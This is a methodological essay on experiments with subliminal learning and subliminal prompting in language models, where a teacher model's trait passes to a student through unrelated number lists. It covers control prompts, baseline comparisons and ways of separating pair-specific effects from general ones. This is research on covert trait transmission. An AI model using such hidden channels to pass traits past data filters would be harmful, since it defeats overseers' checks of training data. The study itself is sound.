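# Telling prompt effects from transmitted traits in tests of hidden associations in language models

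## Prompted preferences and transmitted traits

In subliminal learning, one language model passes a trait to another through training data that does not mention the trait. In the usual demonstration, researchers instruct a model to love owls and have it write lists of numbers. They train a second model on the lists, ask it for its favourite animal, and find that it answers "owl" more often than it did before training. Cloud and colleagues first described the effect in 2025, and other groups have since reproduced it, including van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*.

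A shorter experiment, with no training, gives a similar-looking result. In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) told a model in its instructions that it loves the number 087, asked for its favourite animal, and saw the probability of "owl" rise. They called this subliminal prompting. They took their prompt templates from the subliminal learning work, so both results are given as the probability that the model answers "owl". However, the two experiments compare different things, so the prompt should not be treated as a quick version of the training run.

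| | Subliminal prompting | Subliminal learning |
|---|---|---|
| Model that answers | The original model, its weights frozen | A student, after fine-tuning on a teacher's numbers |
| Text before the question | A cue, such as a declared love of 087 | No cue |
| Natural comparison | The same model without the cue | The original model, and a student of a teacher without the trait |
| What a rise can establish | The prompt moved the answer | The training moved the answer |

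### Tokens, probabilities and weights

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. A short common word is often a single token, but models differ in how they split numbers. In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, Velmurugan (2026) counts 1,110 tokens in the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3.1 that are strings of one to three digits, so "087" can be one token there. Alibaba's Qwen models split it into several.

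At each step the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. This score is the token's logit, $z_t$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(t \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_t(x)}}{\sum_v e^{z_v(x)}}$$

Here $x$ is all the text so far and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Researchers often work with the logarithm, $\log p(t \mid x) = z_t(x) - \log \sum_v e^{z_v(x)}$. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the probability of "owl" can rise when its own logit rises or when the logits of other tokens fall. The second term of the logarithm is the same for every token, so after any one prompt the gap between the log-probabilities of "owl" and "eagle" equals the gap between their logits. A log scale measures proportional change, so a rise from 0.1% to 1% is as large as a rise from 10% to 100%.

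The text $x$ usually opens with a system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the user's message. Velmurugan's number prompts put the cue there ("You love 087. You think about 087 all the time", and so on). Next come the user's question, "What is your favorite animal?", and the start of a reply, "My favorite animal is the". The score is the log-probability that the next token is the first token of the animal's name.

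A prompt changes $x$ and leaves the model's weights alone. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights. Most of the experiments here use LoRA, a cheap form of it, which Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, write as

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The original weight matrix $W_0$ stays fixed. Training adjusts only $B$ and $A$, two thin matrices whose shared inner dimension $r$ is the rank. The factor $\alpha$ scales what they add to $W_0$. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, rank 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

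### The subliminal learning pipeline

The teacher is most commonly an ordinary model told in its system prompt that it loves owls, thinks about them all the time, and should imbue its answers with that love. The number cue in Velmurugan's experiments uses the same wording, with a number in place of the animal, which is one reason the two experiments are easy to confuse. Some researchers instead fine-tune the preference into the teacher, or install it with a steering vector, a direction added to the model's internal activations.

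The teacher then receives prompts unrelated to animals, each containing a few numbers and a request to continue the list. Van der Weijden and colleagues asked for up to ten more numbers and drew 30,000 completions from each teacher at temperature 1, sampling tokens in proportion to their softmax probabilities. They filtered out completions that contained anything other than correctly separated numbers, or too many numbers. They kept 10,000 of the remaining completions per teacher so that every student trained on the same amount of data.

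The student starts from the same original model, without the owl prompt. Fine-tuning minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)}\left[\log p_{\text{student}}(z \mid x)\right]$$

where $x$ is now a request for numbers, $z$ is the teacher's completion and $\theta$ stands for the weights in training. In words, the training makes the teacher's numbers more probable. No term in the loss refers to owls, so whatever happens to "owl" is a by-product.

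Researchers evaluate the student by asking for its favourite animal in many phrasings. Nief and colleagues used 50 prompts, sampled 100 answers to each, and recorded how often the answer contained the target word. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, counted an answer only if the animal appeared in its first five tokens. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used base models, which have had no training as chat assistants, and measured the probability of the animal token directly. None of these tests gives the student a number cue or mentions owls.

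One more model belongs to the pipeline: the control student, which goes through the same fine-tuning on numbers from a teacher without the trait.

### Salience effects

Suppose that "owl" has a probability of 1% with no cue, 4% after the prompt about 087, and typically 3% after the same prompt with each of a hundred other numbers (the figures are invented). Most of the rise then has nothing to do with 087. It comes from telling the model that it loves some number, or from opening with emphatic talk of favourites. A comparison with only the no-cue figure would wrongly attribute the whole fourfold increase to 087.

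Write $s_0(a \mid n)$ for the frozen model's log-probability of answer $a$ after cue $n$, and $s_0(a)$ for the same quantity with no cue. A salience effect is a difference between the average over many cues and the baseline:

$$\operatorname{mean}_{n'} s_0(a \mid n') - s_0(a)$$

Comparing one cue with no cue cannot remove the effect of salience. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, measure the effect of a number as the ratio of the animal's probability after "you love $n$" to its probability after an empty prompt. That ratio is a fair measure of how much the probability changed, but it includes the effect of salience along with every other cause.

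Changing only the system prompt can greatly change how often a model names a particular animal. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned students on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers with an empty system prompt, then tested them with different system prompts. The students answered "wolf" 1.6% to 2.6% of the time, depending on the LoRA rank, when the prompt introduced the model as Qwen, and 15.5% to 19.1% of the time when it introduced the model as ChatGPT. At each rank the weights were identical, and neither prompt contained a number or an animal. If an experimenter had added a number to only one of those prompts, they could easily have attributed the difference to the number.

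### Ordinary links of meaning

Some cues change a model's answer because the cue and the answer are related in meaning. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) call one form of this semantic leakage. They gave models a control prompt, such as "His favorite food is", and a test prompt that added an irrelevant preference before it, such as "He likes koalas." GPT-4o completed this test prompt with eucalyptus leaves. Their score is the share of cases in which the test completion is closer in meaning to the added concept than the control completion is, with 50% indicating no leakage. All 13 models they tested scored between 61% and 86%, depending on the model and the measure of similarity. A general disturbance from the extra sentence would not produce this result, because it would not shift answers towards the added concept in particular.

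Numbers carry meanings too. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *It's Owl in the Numbers* suggested that 747 might call up "eagle" in many models, and added that people would find this obvious because of the aircraft. The same comment has a more obscure example: 121 and the owl, by way of an 1827 book on American birds with a snowy owl on plate 121. (The commenter had seen some models make the connection, though only weakly on a recent try.)

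If 747 works through the aircraft, the word for the aircraft should work as well. So the meaning account predicts two differences, both positive:

$$s_0(\text{eagle} \mid 747) - \operatorname{mean}_{n'} s_0(\text{eagle} \mid n')$$

$$s_0(\text{eagle} \mid \text{jumbo jets}) - \operatorname{mean}_{m'} s_0(\text{eagle} \mid m')$$

where $n'$ runs over other numbers and $m'$ over other things a prompt might declare a love for. A rise with 747 and none with jumbo jets would count against the aircraft as the route, although some other familiar link might still exist.

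### A specific association in the frozen model

The claim about 087 and "owl" is stronger and stranger. Zur and colleagues propose token entanglement: raising the probability of one token also raises that of an unrelated one, and the reverse, because the model has to fit tens of thousands of tokens into an internal space of only a few thousand dimensions. To support a claim about this pair, a test has to remove the general effect of the cue and the general effect of the answer. A difference of differences does both:

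$$\left[s_0(\text{owl} \mid 087) - s_0(\text{eagle} \mid 087)\right] - \operatorname{mean}_{n'}\left[s_0(\text{owl} \mid n') - s_0(\text{eagle} \mid n')\right]$$

In practice, the average of many other animals should replace the eagle. The softmax denominator cancels inside each bracket, leaving only logits. In the invented example, 087 brought "owl" to 4%, while a typical number brought it to 3%. At most, this relative increase of a third can be attributed to 087. If 087 also raises every other animal by a third over its typical value, the expression is zero.

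This danger appears in the published data, at least in the reverse direction, where the prompt names an animal and the researcher looks at numbers. The LessWrong post *Was it owl a dream* reanalysed the logit changes that Zur and colleagues released for ten animals. Declaring a love of peacocks raised the logits of the most affected number tokens by about 9 each. For the octopus, even the number with the most positive change fell by 0.06. Most of the variation was between animals, and the "entangled" numbers were the upper tail of a shift that the other numbers shared. The author describes the reanalysis as one night's work, and it proves nothing, but picking the number with the largest rise and then reporting that it rose is circular.

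The formula would also give 747 and "eagle" a positive score. A positive score is therefore not enough to distinguish an entangled pair from one with an ordinary explanation that nobody has thought of. In these experiments, "unrelated" means only that the experimenters know of no relation. For example, one commenter on that post read the digits of an owl-linked number as a crude spelling of "OWL", which would make the link a matter of internet slang.

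### What "learned" means here

Zur and colleagues write that "owl" and "087" can become "entangled during training", meaning the original model's training, before the experiment. A frozen model learned all its associations this way, including the one between koalas and eucalyptus. The sentence "the model has learned to associate 087 with owls" is therefore true of any frozen model that has the association, and it doesn't show whether a student acquired anything from a teacher.

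Chauhan and Shah compared a small Llama base model with its instruction-tuned version, which had additional training to follow instructions. For each of 20 animals, they took the number with the largest effect. That number raised the animal's probability above its no-cue level for 18 animals in the instruction-tuned version but only one in the base version. Yet the output vectors that turn internal states into logits were nearly the same in both (a correlation of 0.979). They propose that instruction training activated a geometry inherited from the base model, and they call the evidence suggestive.

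If even the best number almost never helped in the base model, a simpler explanation is that "you love $n$" perhaps lowers the probability of all animals in that model, which would be a general effect of the prompt. Chauhan and Shah acknowledge that the base model may just not treat the sentence as an instruction. They propose repeating the test with a neutral cue, "the number is $n$", to find out whether the effect depends on the mention of love.

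### When a change counts as transmission

Morgulis and Hewitt give the definition that this subject needs. A trait transfers if fine-tuning on the teacher's data raises the probability of the target answer relative to both the base model and a control model fine-tuned on data generated without the trait. With $p_S$, $p_0$ and $p_C$ for the student, the base model and the control student, all answering the same question $q$ with no cue:

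$$p_S(a \mid q) > p_0(a \mid q) \quad \text{and} \quad p_S(a \mid q) > p_C(a \mid q)$$

Comparing the student with both the base model and a control student guards against two different mistakes. Suppose the base model answers "owl" 5% of the time and the student 12%. If the control student also reaches 12%, the increase comes from fine-tuning on number lists in general, not from the teacher's preference for owls. If instead the student answers "owl" 4% of the time and the control 1%, the student exceeds its control but answers "owl" less often than the model did before training.

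Some studies require only the comparison with a control student. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) defines transfer as the student's rate of choosing the target minus the control student's, and Tang and colleagues likewise subtract a matched control. This is defensible because the difference from the control estimates the effect of the teacher's trait. In the example of 4% against 1%, the trait made a difference of three points, but it did not give the student a preference that the original model lacked. The claim that a student *acquired* a love of owls therefore also requires a comparison with the base model.

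Training might also make the "owl" token more salient in every context, in which case answering "owl" to a question about favourite animals would not show a preference. Tang and colleagues check for this by measuring the same token after arithmetic and general-knowledge prompts, where an animal would be a very odd continuation. In their smallest model, the rise was much stronger on the preference questions.

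Of the three probabilities in the definition, the number prompt supplies only $p_0$, its baseline. It could still be relevant to how transmission works. Zur and colleagues reason that a teacher with a raised probability of "owl" writes 087 more often, that the student learns to write 087 more often, and that the student's probability of "owl" rises as a result. But the last step requires a link between two tokens the model might write, and their prompt puts 087 in the text the model reads. Velmurugan, who studied the prompting effect in frozen models in much greater detail, concludes that such results do not establish what causes traits to transfer in training.

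## What the number-prompt experiment shows

### From an animal to a number and back

The experiment has two steps, which run in opposite directions. In the first, Zur and colleagues told a model in its system prompt that it loves owls, then asked for its favourite animal. "Owl" was the most probable next token, but they looked further down the distribution for the most probable numbers. The model would almost never answer this question with a number, but the softmax gives every token some probability, and the owl prompt had made 087 more probable.

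The second step uses the subliminal prompt, which says "You love the number 087" instead of mentioning owls. If the link between "owl" and 087 runs both ways, the probability of "owl" should rise.

The animal's probability did rise, but the size of the increase varied widely between animal-number pairs. In Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, "cat" went from 1% to 90% under the number 23. "Owl" started at 1% and became one of the five most probable tokens under 087, but that increase could be very small. A token in fifth place can have at most 20%, and it may have only 2% if the first few tokens have most of the probability. The method worked for 12 of 18 animals.

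The cat result is large, a ninetyfold rise (4.5 in natural logarithms). On its own, it doesn't show that 23 is special, because 24 might have produced the same rise.

Results for several animals together could settle this without further controls, because probabilities add up to one. Suppose another number took "bear" above 50% in the same model. "Cat" would then be below 50% under that number, compared with 90% under 23, and "bear" would be below 10% under 23. A general effect of loving numbers could not produce both results, so the choice of number would have to matter. A dozen small rises, say from 1% to 3%, would not show this, because a single prompt could raise all twelve animals by that much at once. Two animals with very high rates are therefore better evidence on this question than a count of 12 successes.

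Zur and colleagues describe searching for numeric tokens in the model's vocabulary, and they explain the results by entanglement between single tokens. But *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 uses one token per digit, and a table of token codes in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) shows the 7B model splitting 10, 11, 12, 15 and 20 into two tokens each. So the model receives 23 as "2" followed by "3", and 23 has no output vector of its own that could lie close to the vector for "cat". The rise in "cat" is still real, but the explanation needs to be restated in terms of the digits, their order, or the number that the model puts together from them.

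A student poster offers some evidence for the last of these. In *Mechanisms of Subliminal Learning*, Boonbandansook, Chooi and colleagues rewrote an entangled number in other scripts. The animal's probability rose from 1% to 93% with the ordinary decimal number, and reached 75% with Roman numerals, 71% with Chinese numerals and 34% with Thai numerals. Roman numerals are letters, so the usual digit tokens cannot explain the Roman result. The poster gives no rate for an unmatched number written in the same ways, so either a link between the animal and the number's value or a general effect of loving a number in any script would explain the results. The poster also describes the effect as persisting only sometimes, so these figures may come from a favourable case.

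### Shared successes and failures

Zur and colleagues compared their results for 18 animals with the original subliminal learning results, in which training on a teacher's numbers had worked for 7 of 18. Both methods worked for bear, cat and penguin and failed for bull, dog and lion. The researchers inferred that token entanglement drives both subliminal learning and the number-prompt effect.

Some overlap would occur by chance. If the two methods had nothing in common, one would expect $12 \times 7/18 \approx 4.7$ animals to succeed under both and $6 \times 11/18 \approx 3.7$ to fail under both. Three examples of each are therefore no evidence of a connection by themselves. If instead all seven of the learning successes were among the 12 prompting successes, the probability of that by chance would be

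$$\binom{12}{7}\Big/\binom{18}{7} = \frac{792}{31{,}824} \approx 2.5\%$$

which would be fairly good evidence of some connection. The argument needs the full list for both methods, and the six examples cannot replace it.

Even if the overlap is real, it may arise because some animals are easier to get a model to name than others, whatever the method. The model might always be close to answering "cat", so that a number prompt, fine-tuning or a change of persona would all bring it out, while only a direct instruction would bring out "bull". The two lists of successes would then match even if the methods worked in completely different ways.

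The effect of number prompts differs greatly between animals. Chauhan and Shah tried them on 56 animals in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and reported the best number for each. The probability of "hawks" rose about 450-fold. Every number they tried for "dogs" made that answer much rarer, and even the best one cut its probability to a tenth of the no-cue level. "Cats" rose only 1.5-fold, although "cat" was the featured example in Qwen. Training results vary by animal too. When van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the original experiment, they found a higher baseline for "dragon" and a larger absolute increase after fine-tuning, though not necessarily a larger relative one.

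Velmurugan checked more directly whether three measurements on a frozen model could predict transfer to students for 16 animals. None passed the threshold set for the test. A published steering benchmark correlated more strongly with transfer, at 0.77. This is roughly what one would expect if it is easier to make a model favor some animals than others, whatever method is used. But one would also expect it if fine-tuning on a teacher's numbers works by installing something like a steering vector, as some researchers believe, so the correlation can't distinguish between the two explanations. Each animal's outcome also came from a single training run.

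A better test would measure each animal's average response to many random numbers, which is a fair estimate of how easily prompts raise that response. The experimenter could then test whether the *extra* rise from the animal's own number predicts which traits students acquire. If only the average response predicts this, the shared successes come from animals that respond easily to prompts in general and provide no evidence about particular numbers.

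Zur and colleagues also took the score of 12 against 7 as a hint that adding entangled numbers to the training data would strengthen subliminal learning. This is reasonable to try, but the comparison is not very informative. For the prompts, the experimenters picked a number separately for each animal and told the model to love that number. A teacher's number lists contain no such instruction, and nobody picks the numbers for their effect on the answer.

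### Objections to the token explanation

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in a LessWrong comment that the prompts do not directly test whether "owl" and 087 share space in the model's output layer.

Roger suggested several direct tests. One is to have the model repeat the word "owl" and check whether 087 has a higher log-probability than other numbers where the next "owl" should appear. Another is to check whether the vector for "owl" is closer to the vector for 087 than to those for other numbers. He also proposed taking the direction that separates "owl" from some other animal, removing it from the vector the model uses to read 087, and checking whether the link to owls weakens more than the link to the other animal. Velmurugan has since compared the vectors and found that their similarity only weakly predicts a number's effect.

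Another commenter questioned the premise that a shortage of dimensions forces unrelated tokens to overlap. The cosine between two random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.017 when $d$ is 3,500. A model can therefore represent far more tokens than it has dimensions and still keep nearly all pairs close to perpendicular. If "owl" and 087 do overlap strongly, something in training must have caused the overlap, because a shortage of dimensions is not enough to explain it.

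The LessWrong reanalysis raises a different doubt, about using an animal prompt to pick the numbers. The shifts in the number logits depended mostly on the animal, so the author suspects that the chosen numbers are not entangled in any meaningful way. The author called this suggestive rather than conclusive, and noted that the ten animals in the data do not include the owl.

Another reason for caution about the reanalysis is that adding the same amount to every logit in the vocabulary leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The shift of about 9 for the top peacock numbers might therefore be partly or wholly a shift in every logit, and the contrast with the octopus may mean less than it seems to. Differences between numbers under the *same* animal don't have this problem, and here the reanalysis uses a fair standard, which is that a number counts as special only if it stands out from other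 numbers by more than numbers ordinarily differ.

In Llama 3.1, a number's log-probability after an animal prompt only weakly predicts, on average, the animal's log-probability after a prompt with that number. Velmurugan measured both for 18 animals and all 1,110 short numbers, then calculated the correlation across the numbers for each animal. The average correlation was 0.11 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.08 in the 70-billion-parameter model.

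So the link runs both ways, but weakly, and a correlation of 0.11 makes the first step a poor way to find effective cues. If the scores are roughly normal, the top number out of 1,110 lies about 3.3 standard deviations above the average in the first step, but is expected to lie only $0.11 \times 3.3 \approx 0.36$ standard deviations above it in the second. Some of this advantage may not be specific to the animal, because numbers that the model tends to write anyway might also raise every animal's score.

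### Separating the animal, the number and the pair

The animal, the number and the particular combination of the two can each contribute to a shift, and a simple calculation separates them. Let $y_{an}$ be the shift in the log-probability of animal $a$ when the prompt declares a love of number $n$, measured from the no-cue baseline. It breaks down as

$$y_{an} = \mu + \alpha_a + \beta_n + \gamma_{an}$$

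The overall mean $\mu$ is the average shift over all animals and numbers. The animal effect $\alpha_a$ is how much more than this the animal rises under numbers in general, and the number effect $\beta_n$ is how much more the number raises animals in general. What remains is the pairing term:

$$\gamma_{an} = y_{an} - \operatorname{mean}_{n'} y_{an'} - \operatorname{mean}_{a'} y_{a'n} + \mu$$

A specific association between an animal and a number has to appear in $\gamma_{an}$. Here is an example with invented shifts, in natural logarithms:

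| | 023 | 087 | 512 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.700 |
| Owl | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.733 |
| Mean | 2.250 | 2.400 | 2.000 | 2.217 |

Cat with 023 has the largest shift in the table. A shift of 4.0 is a 55-fold rise in probability, and in a bar chart it would dwarf the 3.7-fold rise for owl with 087. The pairing terms come out the other way round:

$$\gamma_{\text{cat},023} = 4.0 - 3.700 - 2.250 + 2.217 \approx 0.27$$

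$$\gamma_{\text{owl},087} = 1.3 - 0.733 - 2.400 + 2.217 \approx 0.38$$

Cats rise a lot under every number, so 023 adds little for them. Owls hardly rise under 023 or 512 but rise noticeably more under 087. The animal effect accounts for 95% of the variation in the table (the sum of squared deviations from the overall mean), and the pairing terms account for about 3%. The reanalysis describes this kind of pattern, which is compatible with a real association for one pair.

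The no-cue baseline does not affect the pairing term, because it depends only on the animal and cancels when one subtracts the animal's mean. An experimenter who cares only about specific associations could skip the no-cue prompt and use the log-probabilities under the different numbers. The baseline is needed to estimate $\mu$ and $\alpha_a$, which describe the general effects of number prompts.

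A table with two animals has an obvious limitation, though. The pairing terms in each column must add up to zero, so cat with 087 scores −0.38, the exact mirror image of owl with 087. The data cannot tell a number that favours owls from one that disfavours cats. A small table also shrinks real associations. If one pair has an extra shift of $\delta$ and no other pair has any, its pairing term in a table of $A$ animals and $N$ numbers is

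$$\gamma = \delta\left(1-\frac{1}{A}\right)\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

With two animals and three numbers, this is a third of $\delta$. With 18 animals and 1,000 numbers, it is 94% of $\delta$, and the mirror images become negligible.

One table is also not enough to show that a pairing term holds across phrasings of the question. Running the same prompt again gives essentially the same log-probabilities, so the experimenter should vary the wording instead. If $\gamma_{\text{owl},087}$ is 0.38 for "What is your favorite animal?" but −0.2 for "Which animal do you like best?", then the 0.38 was specific to the first phrasing. The experimenter should therefore compute the table for many phrasings and check whether the term keeps its sign and approximate size.

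### Choosing the number

Anyone who tries enough numbers will find one that seems to work. Suppose that no number has any lasting link to owls, but accidents of wording make the pairing terms vary with a standard deviation of 0.3. The largest pairing term among 1,000 numbers will then be about 0.97, or 3.2 standard deviations above zero. That is a 2.6-fold rise specific to owls, and it remains after all the necessary subtractions, but it is due to chance and is not evidence of a lasting link.

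The same problem affects counts of successful animals. Chauhan and Shah found that 52 of their 56 animals (93%) rose above their no-cue probability. Because they scored each animal by the best of the numbers they tested, chance could produce a similar figure. If each number had even odds of raising an animal's probability, independently of the others, at least one of four numbers would raise it $1 - (1/2)^4 \approx 94\%$ of the time. They also report that the probabilities of 35 animals rose more than tenfold. Chance of this kind doesn't explain rises of that size, but a general effect of the prompt on rare answers could.

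This criticism applies less to Zur and colleagues than it might seem. They picked 087 because the owl prompt made it more probable, then reported a different outcome, the probability of "owl" under the number prompt. Picking a number by one measurement and testing it by another is sound practice. The problem would return if someone tried the top twenty numbers for each animal and charted only the best result.

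The general remedy is to choose numbers on one set of prompts and test them on another. With 50 phrasings of the question, an experimenter might use 25 to compute the pairing terms and pick the best number for each animal, then recompute the terms for those same numbers on the other 25. In the example above, where all the variance came from accidents of wording, the winner's 0.97 would fall to about zero on the new phrasings. If half of the variance came from lasting associations, it would fall to about half its original value. The experimenter should report the results from the second set of phrasings for every animal, including those whose numbers stopped working.

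Testing the cue in new wordings also helps. A number found with "You love the number 087" should have the same effect in "087 is the number you care about most". If it doesn't, the effect depends on the original wording, not just the number.

Random selection also avoids this problem. For one experiment, Velmurugan drew 256 three-digit numbers by a random shuffle before looking at any outcomes, and scored each animal by its logit minus the average of the other animals' logits. This design cannot single out a striking number-animal pair, but its averages aren't biased by hand-picking numbers.

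In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) searched for the most effective prompts, which made selection unavoidable. They gave models a list of ten animals and asked whether they preferred the number 5 or the number 7. After testing thousands of random lists, they estimated how much each animal in each position pushed the answer towards 5, and used the estimates to build lists that would push it strongly towards either number. Models that reason before answering vary from run to run, so to account for selection they picked the winning lists on one batch of answers and measured their effect on 100 new ones. In the new batch, Google's Gemini 3 Flash chose 5 only 1% of the time after one list and 99% of the time after another.

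Sampling new answers to the same prompt helps rule out chance results, but it doesn't show whether the animals would have the same effect in another sentence. Boix-Adsera and Tessler looked at this separately, and their preliminary results suggest that the relative effects of the cues can persist when the surrounding text is paraphrased.

### Control prompts

Estimating the pairing term requires a full grid of animals and numbers. A smaller experiment on one pair can provide much of the same information with a few well-chosen prompts that each share some features with "You love the number 087" and lack others.

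| Control prompt | What it keeps | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| "You love the number 512", and many other random numbers | The declaration of love, and a number as its object | Which number it is |
| "You love the number 23", picked for cats | All of the above, and a number that passed the same selection | Which animal the number was for |
| "You love teapots", and many other objects | The declaration of love | The object is not a number |
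| "The number is 087" | The number itself | The declaration of love is gone |

Random numbers are the most important control because they show how much of a rise comes from telling the model it loves a number, whichever number that is. They are also the easiest control to add. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) included ten random numbers for this reason in *Thought Virus*, a study of several models in conversation. They found that random numbers could also make the target animal considerably more likely, and noted that earlier work on subliminal prompting does not always report such a control.

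How much the probability of "owl" varies across random numbers matters as much as its average. If it ranges from 1% to 8%, then a probability of 4% under 087 is unremarkable. With 99 random numbers, the experimenter can report where 087 ranks among the 100, provided they chose 087 using different prompts from those used for the ranking.

A number selected for another animal is a better control than a random number, because the search might favour unusual numbers that disturb the model's answers more than most, whatever the question. If so, the number found for cats should also make the model more likely to name owls, and 087, the number found for owls, should make it more likely to name cats. If each number mainly raises the probability of its own animal, this explanation does not account for the effect.

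The prompt "You love teapots" tests whether the loved object has to be a number. If teapots, violins and staplers raise the probability of "owl" as much as random numbers do, the declaration of love is responsible, not the numbers. Some objects, such as forests, could raise it simply because they are related to owls in meaning, so a long list of ordinary objects is safer than a single carefully chosen one.

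The neutral prompt, "The number is 087", keeps the number and drops the love. It is tempting to compare it directly with "You love the number 087", but the two sentences differ in their general effect on the answer as well as in any specific effect. The proper comparison uses random numbers in both wordings. Write $s_w(\text{owl} \mid n)$ for the log-probability of "owl" when the number $n$ appears in wording $w$. The advantage of 087 in that wording is

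$$D_w = s_w(\text{owl} \mid 087) - \operatorname{mean}_{n'} s_w(\text{owl} \mid n')$$

If $D$ is about as large in the neutral wording as in the loving one, mentioning 087 is enough to favour owls. If $D$ is positive in the loving wording and zero in the neutral one, the link depends on the prompt presenting 087 as something the model likes. If $D$ is zero in both, 087 has no special effect on owls. To rule out the possibility that 087 makes every animal more likely, the experimenter would also subtract the same quantity for other animals, which gives the pairing term again.

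### The base model and the neutral prompt

The neutral prompt matters most for the contrast Chauhan and Shah found between an instruction-tuned model, where 18 of 20 animals were raised, and its base version, where 1 of 20 was. If shared space in the output layer fully explained the effect, the base model should show it too, since its output vectors are almost the same. Their result is therefore evidence against the simplest form of token entanglement, at least in this small model.

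The count of 18 out of 20 animals for the tuned model seems to depend on a low threshold. In an appendix, Chauhan and Shah list four animals for which the effect is absent in both models (elephants, cats, dolphins and dogs), but a count of 18 leaves room for only two exceptions. "Elephants" rose by a factor of 1.9 and "cats" by 1.5, which is enough if any rise counts but apparently too little to be listed as a clear effect. A stricter threshold would lower the tuned model's count, but the contrast with the base model would probably remain, since the base model showed the effect for only one animal.

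Chauhan and Shah call the neutral prompt "the number is $n$" the decisive next test of why the instruction-tuned and base models differ. If instruction training taught the model to activate some mechanism for preferences whenever a prompt talks about loving something, the neutral prompt should not raise the probability of any animal. If the base model is just worse at following instructions, they expect the gap between the models to stay about the same.

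The test might not be so decisive, because "The number is 087" doesn't instruct the model to do anything. If the effect vanished in the tuned model, a supporter of the second explanation could reply that the model had no instruction to follow. A rise under the neutral prompt would be more informative, because it would count against any explanation that requires a declaration of love. Testing both models with "You love teapots" and with a set of random numbers would help to interpret either result.

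Instruction tuning also changes how models choose among arbitrary options. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compares base and tuned models given the same request to pick a number. In all 15 usable pairs, the tuned model spread its choices less evenly. If the same holds for animals, a tuned model gives most of its probability to a few favourites and almost none to "hawks". Any prompt that disturbs the favourites could then multiply the probability of "hawks" many times. A base model's flatter distribution would leave less room for such jumps. Nobody seems to have checked whether this accounts for part of the gap.

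No later study appears to have run Chauhan and Shah's neutral prompt either. Velmurugan used the full loving template throughout. The nearest evidence is Boix-Adsera and Tessler's experiment, which runs in the reverse direction, from animals to numbers. Their prompt is only "Consider these animals:" followed by the list, with no mention of the model liking any of them. By changing only the animals, they could still make Qwen2.5 14B answer 7 with a probability of 99.3%, or 5 with the same probability.

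Salience does not easily explain this result. Every prompt has the same frame and the same number of animals, and the score is the log-odds of 5 against 7, so anything that raises both answers equally cancels out. Unrelated cues can therefore have specific effects on a frozen model even when the prompt doesn't declare love for them. But single animals mostly had weak effects, and the extreme results came from combining ten of them. By this standard, it would be unusual for one number to have an effect as large as that of 23 on "cat", and the declaration of love in that prompt may well explain the difference.

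The extreme lists often pushed other models in the same direction, including models from other families. An accidental overlap between one model's token representations would not carry over like this. Boix-Adsera and Tessler suggest that each cue may have a weak but real correlation with one of the answers, which many models learn from similar text. On that view, a number that favours owls would be linked to them as 747 is to the eagle, but too weakly for anyone to name the connection.

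## How answer frequency and number length distort the score

When asked for their favourite animal, language models name some animals often and others very rarely. Numbers also vary in length. Either difference can make a link between a number and an animal look stronger or weaker than it is, or reverse its sign, depending on how the experimenter turns probabilities into a score.

### Three measures of a shift

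Write $P_0$ for an animal's baseline probability and $P_1$ for its probability after the cue. Researchers measure the change as a ratio, an absolute lift or a log-odds shift:

$$\rho = \frac{P_1}{P_0} \qquad \Delta = P_1 - P_0 \qquad \lambda = \log\frac{P_1}{1-P_1} - \log\frac{P_0}{1-P_0}$$

The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of everything else, so $\lambda$ is the change in the logarithm of the odds. The three measures can rank the same changes very differently:

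| Change | Ratio | Absolute lift | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.3% | 3 | 0.2 points | 1.10 |
| 10% to 30% | 3 | 20 points | 1.35 |
| 50% to 75% | 1.5 | 25 points | 1.10 |

The first and last rows have the same log-odds shift, although the lift in the last row is 125 times as large.

Of the three measures, the log-odds shift $\lambda$ is the closest to how the model computes probabilities. The log-odds of "owl" equal its logit minus $\log \sum_{v \neq \text{owl}} e^{z_v}$, which depends only on the other tokens. If a cue adds $c$ to the logit of "owl" and doesn't change the others, the log-odds rise by exactly $c$, whatever the baseline was. For rare answers, $\log\rho$ is almost the same as $\lambda$, because $1-P$ is close to one both before and after the cue is added. For common answers, the ratio $\rho$ is limited because probabilities can't exceed 100%, so an animal's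 probability can at most double if it starts at 50%.

A very large ratio therefore means the answer was very rare to begin with. In a blog post about the test of 56 animals, Chauhan reports a ratio of 3,363 for hamsters. No probability can exceed one, so "hamsters" must have started below 0.03%. We can't tell from the ratio alone whether "hamsters" became a likely answer or stayed a rare one.

The three measures always show the same direction of change, yet Chauhan and Shah count 52 animals that rose by the ratio and only 41 by absolute lift. If any rise qualified, the two counts would match for the same measurements, because $P_1 - P_0$ is positive exactly when $P_1/P_0$ is above one. Picking a different number for each measure would not explain the gap either, because each animal has a single baseline, so the number with the highest ratio also has the highest lift. Chauhan and Shah call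 41 the more conservative count but give no separate threshold for it. Perhaps they left out very small lifts. An animal that goes from 0.0001% to 0.0005% has a ratio of 5 but a lift that rounds to zero.

### The baseline on both sides

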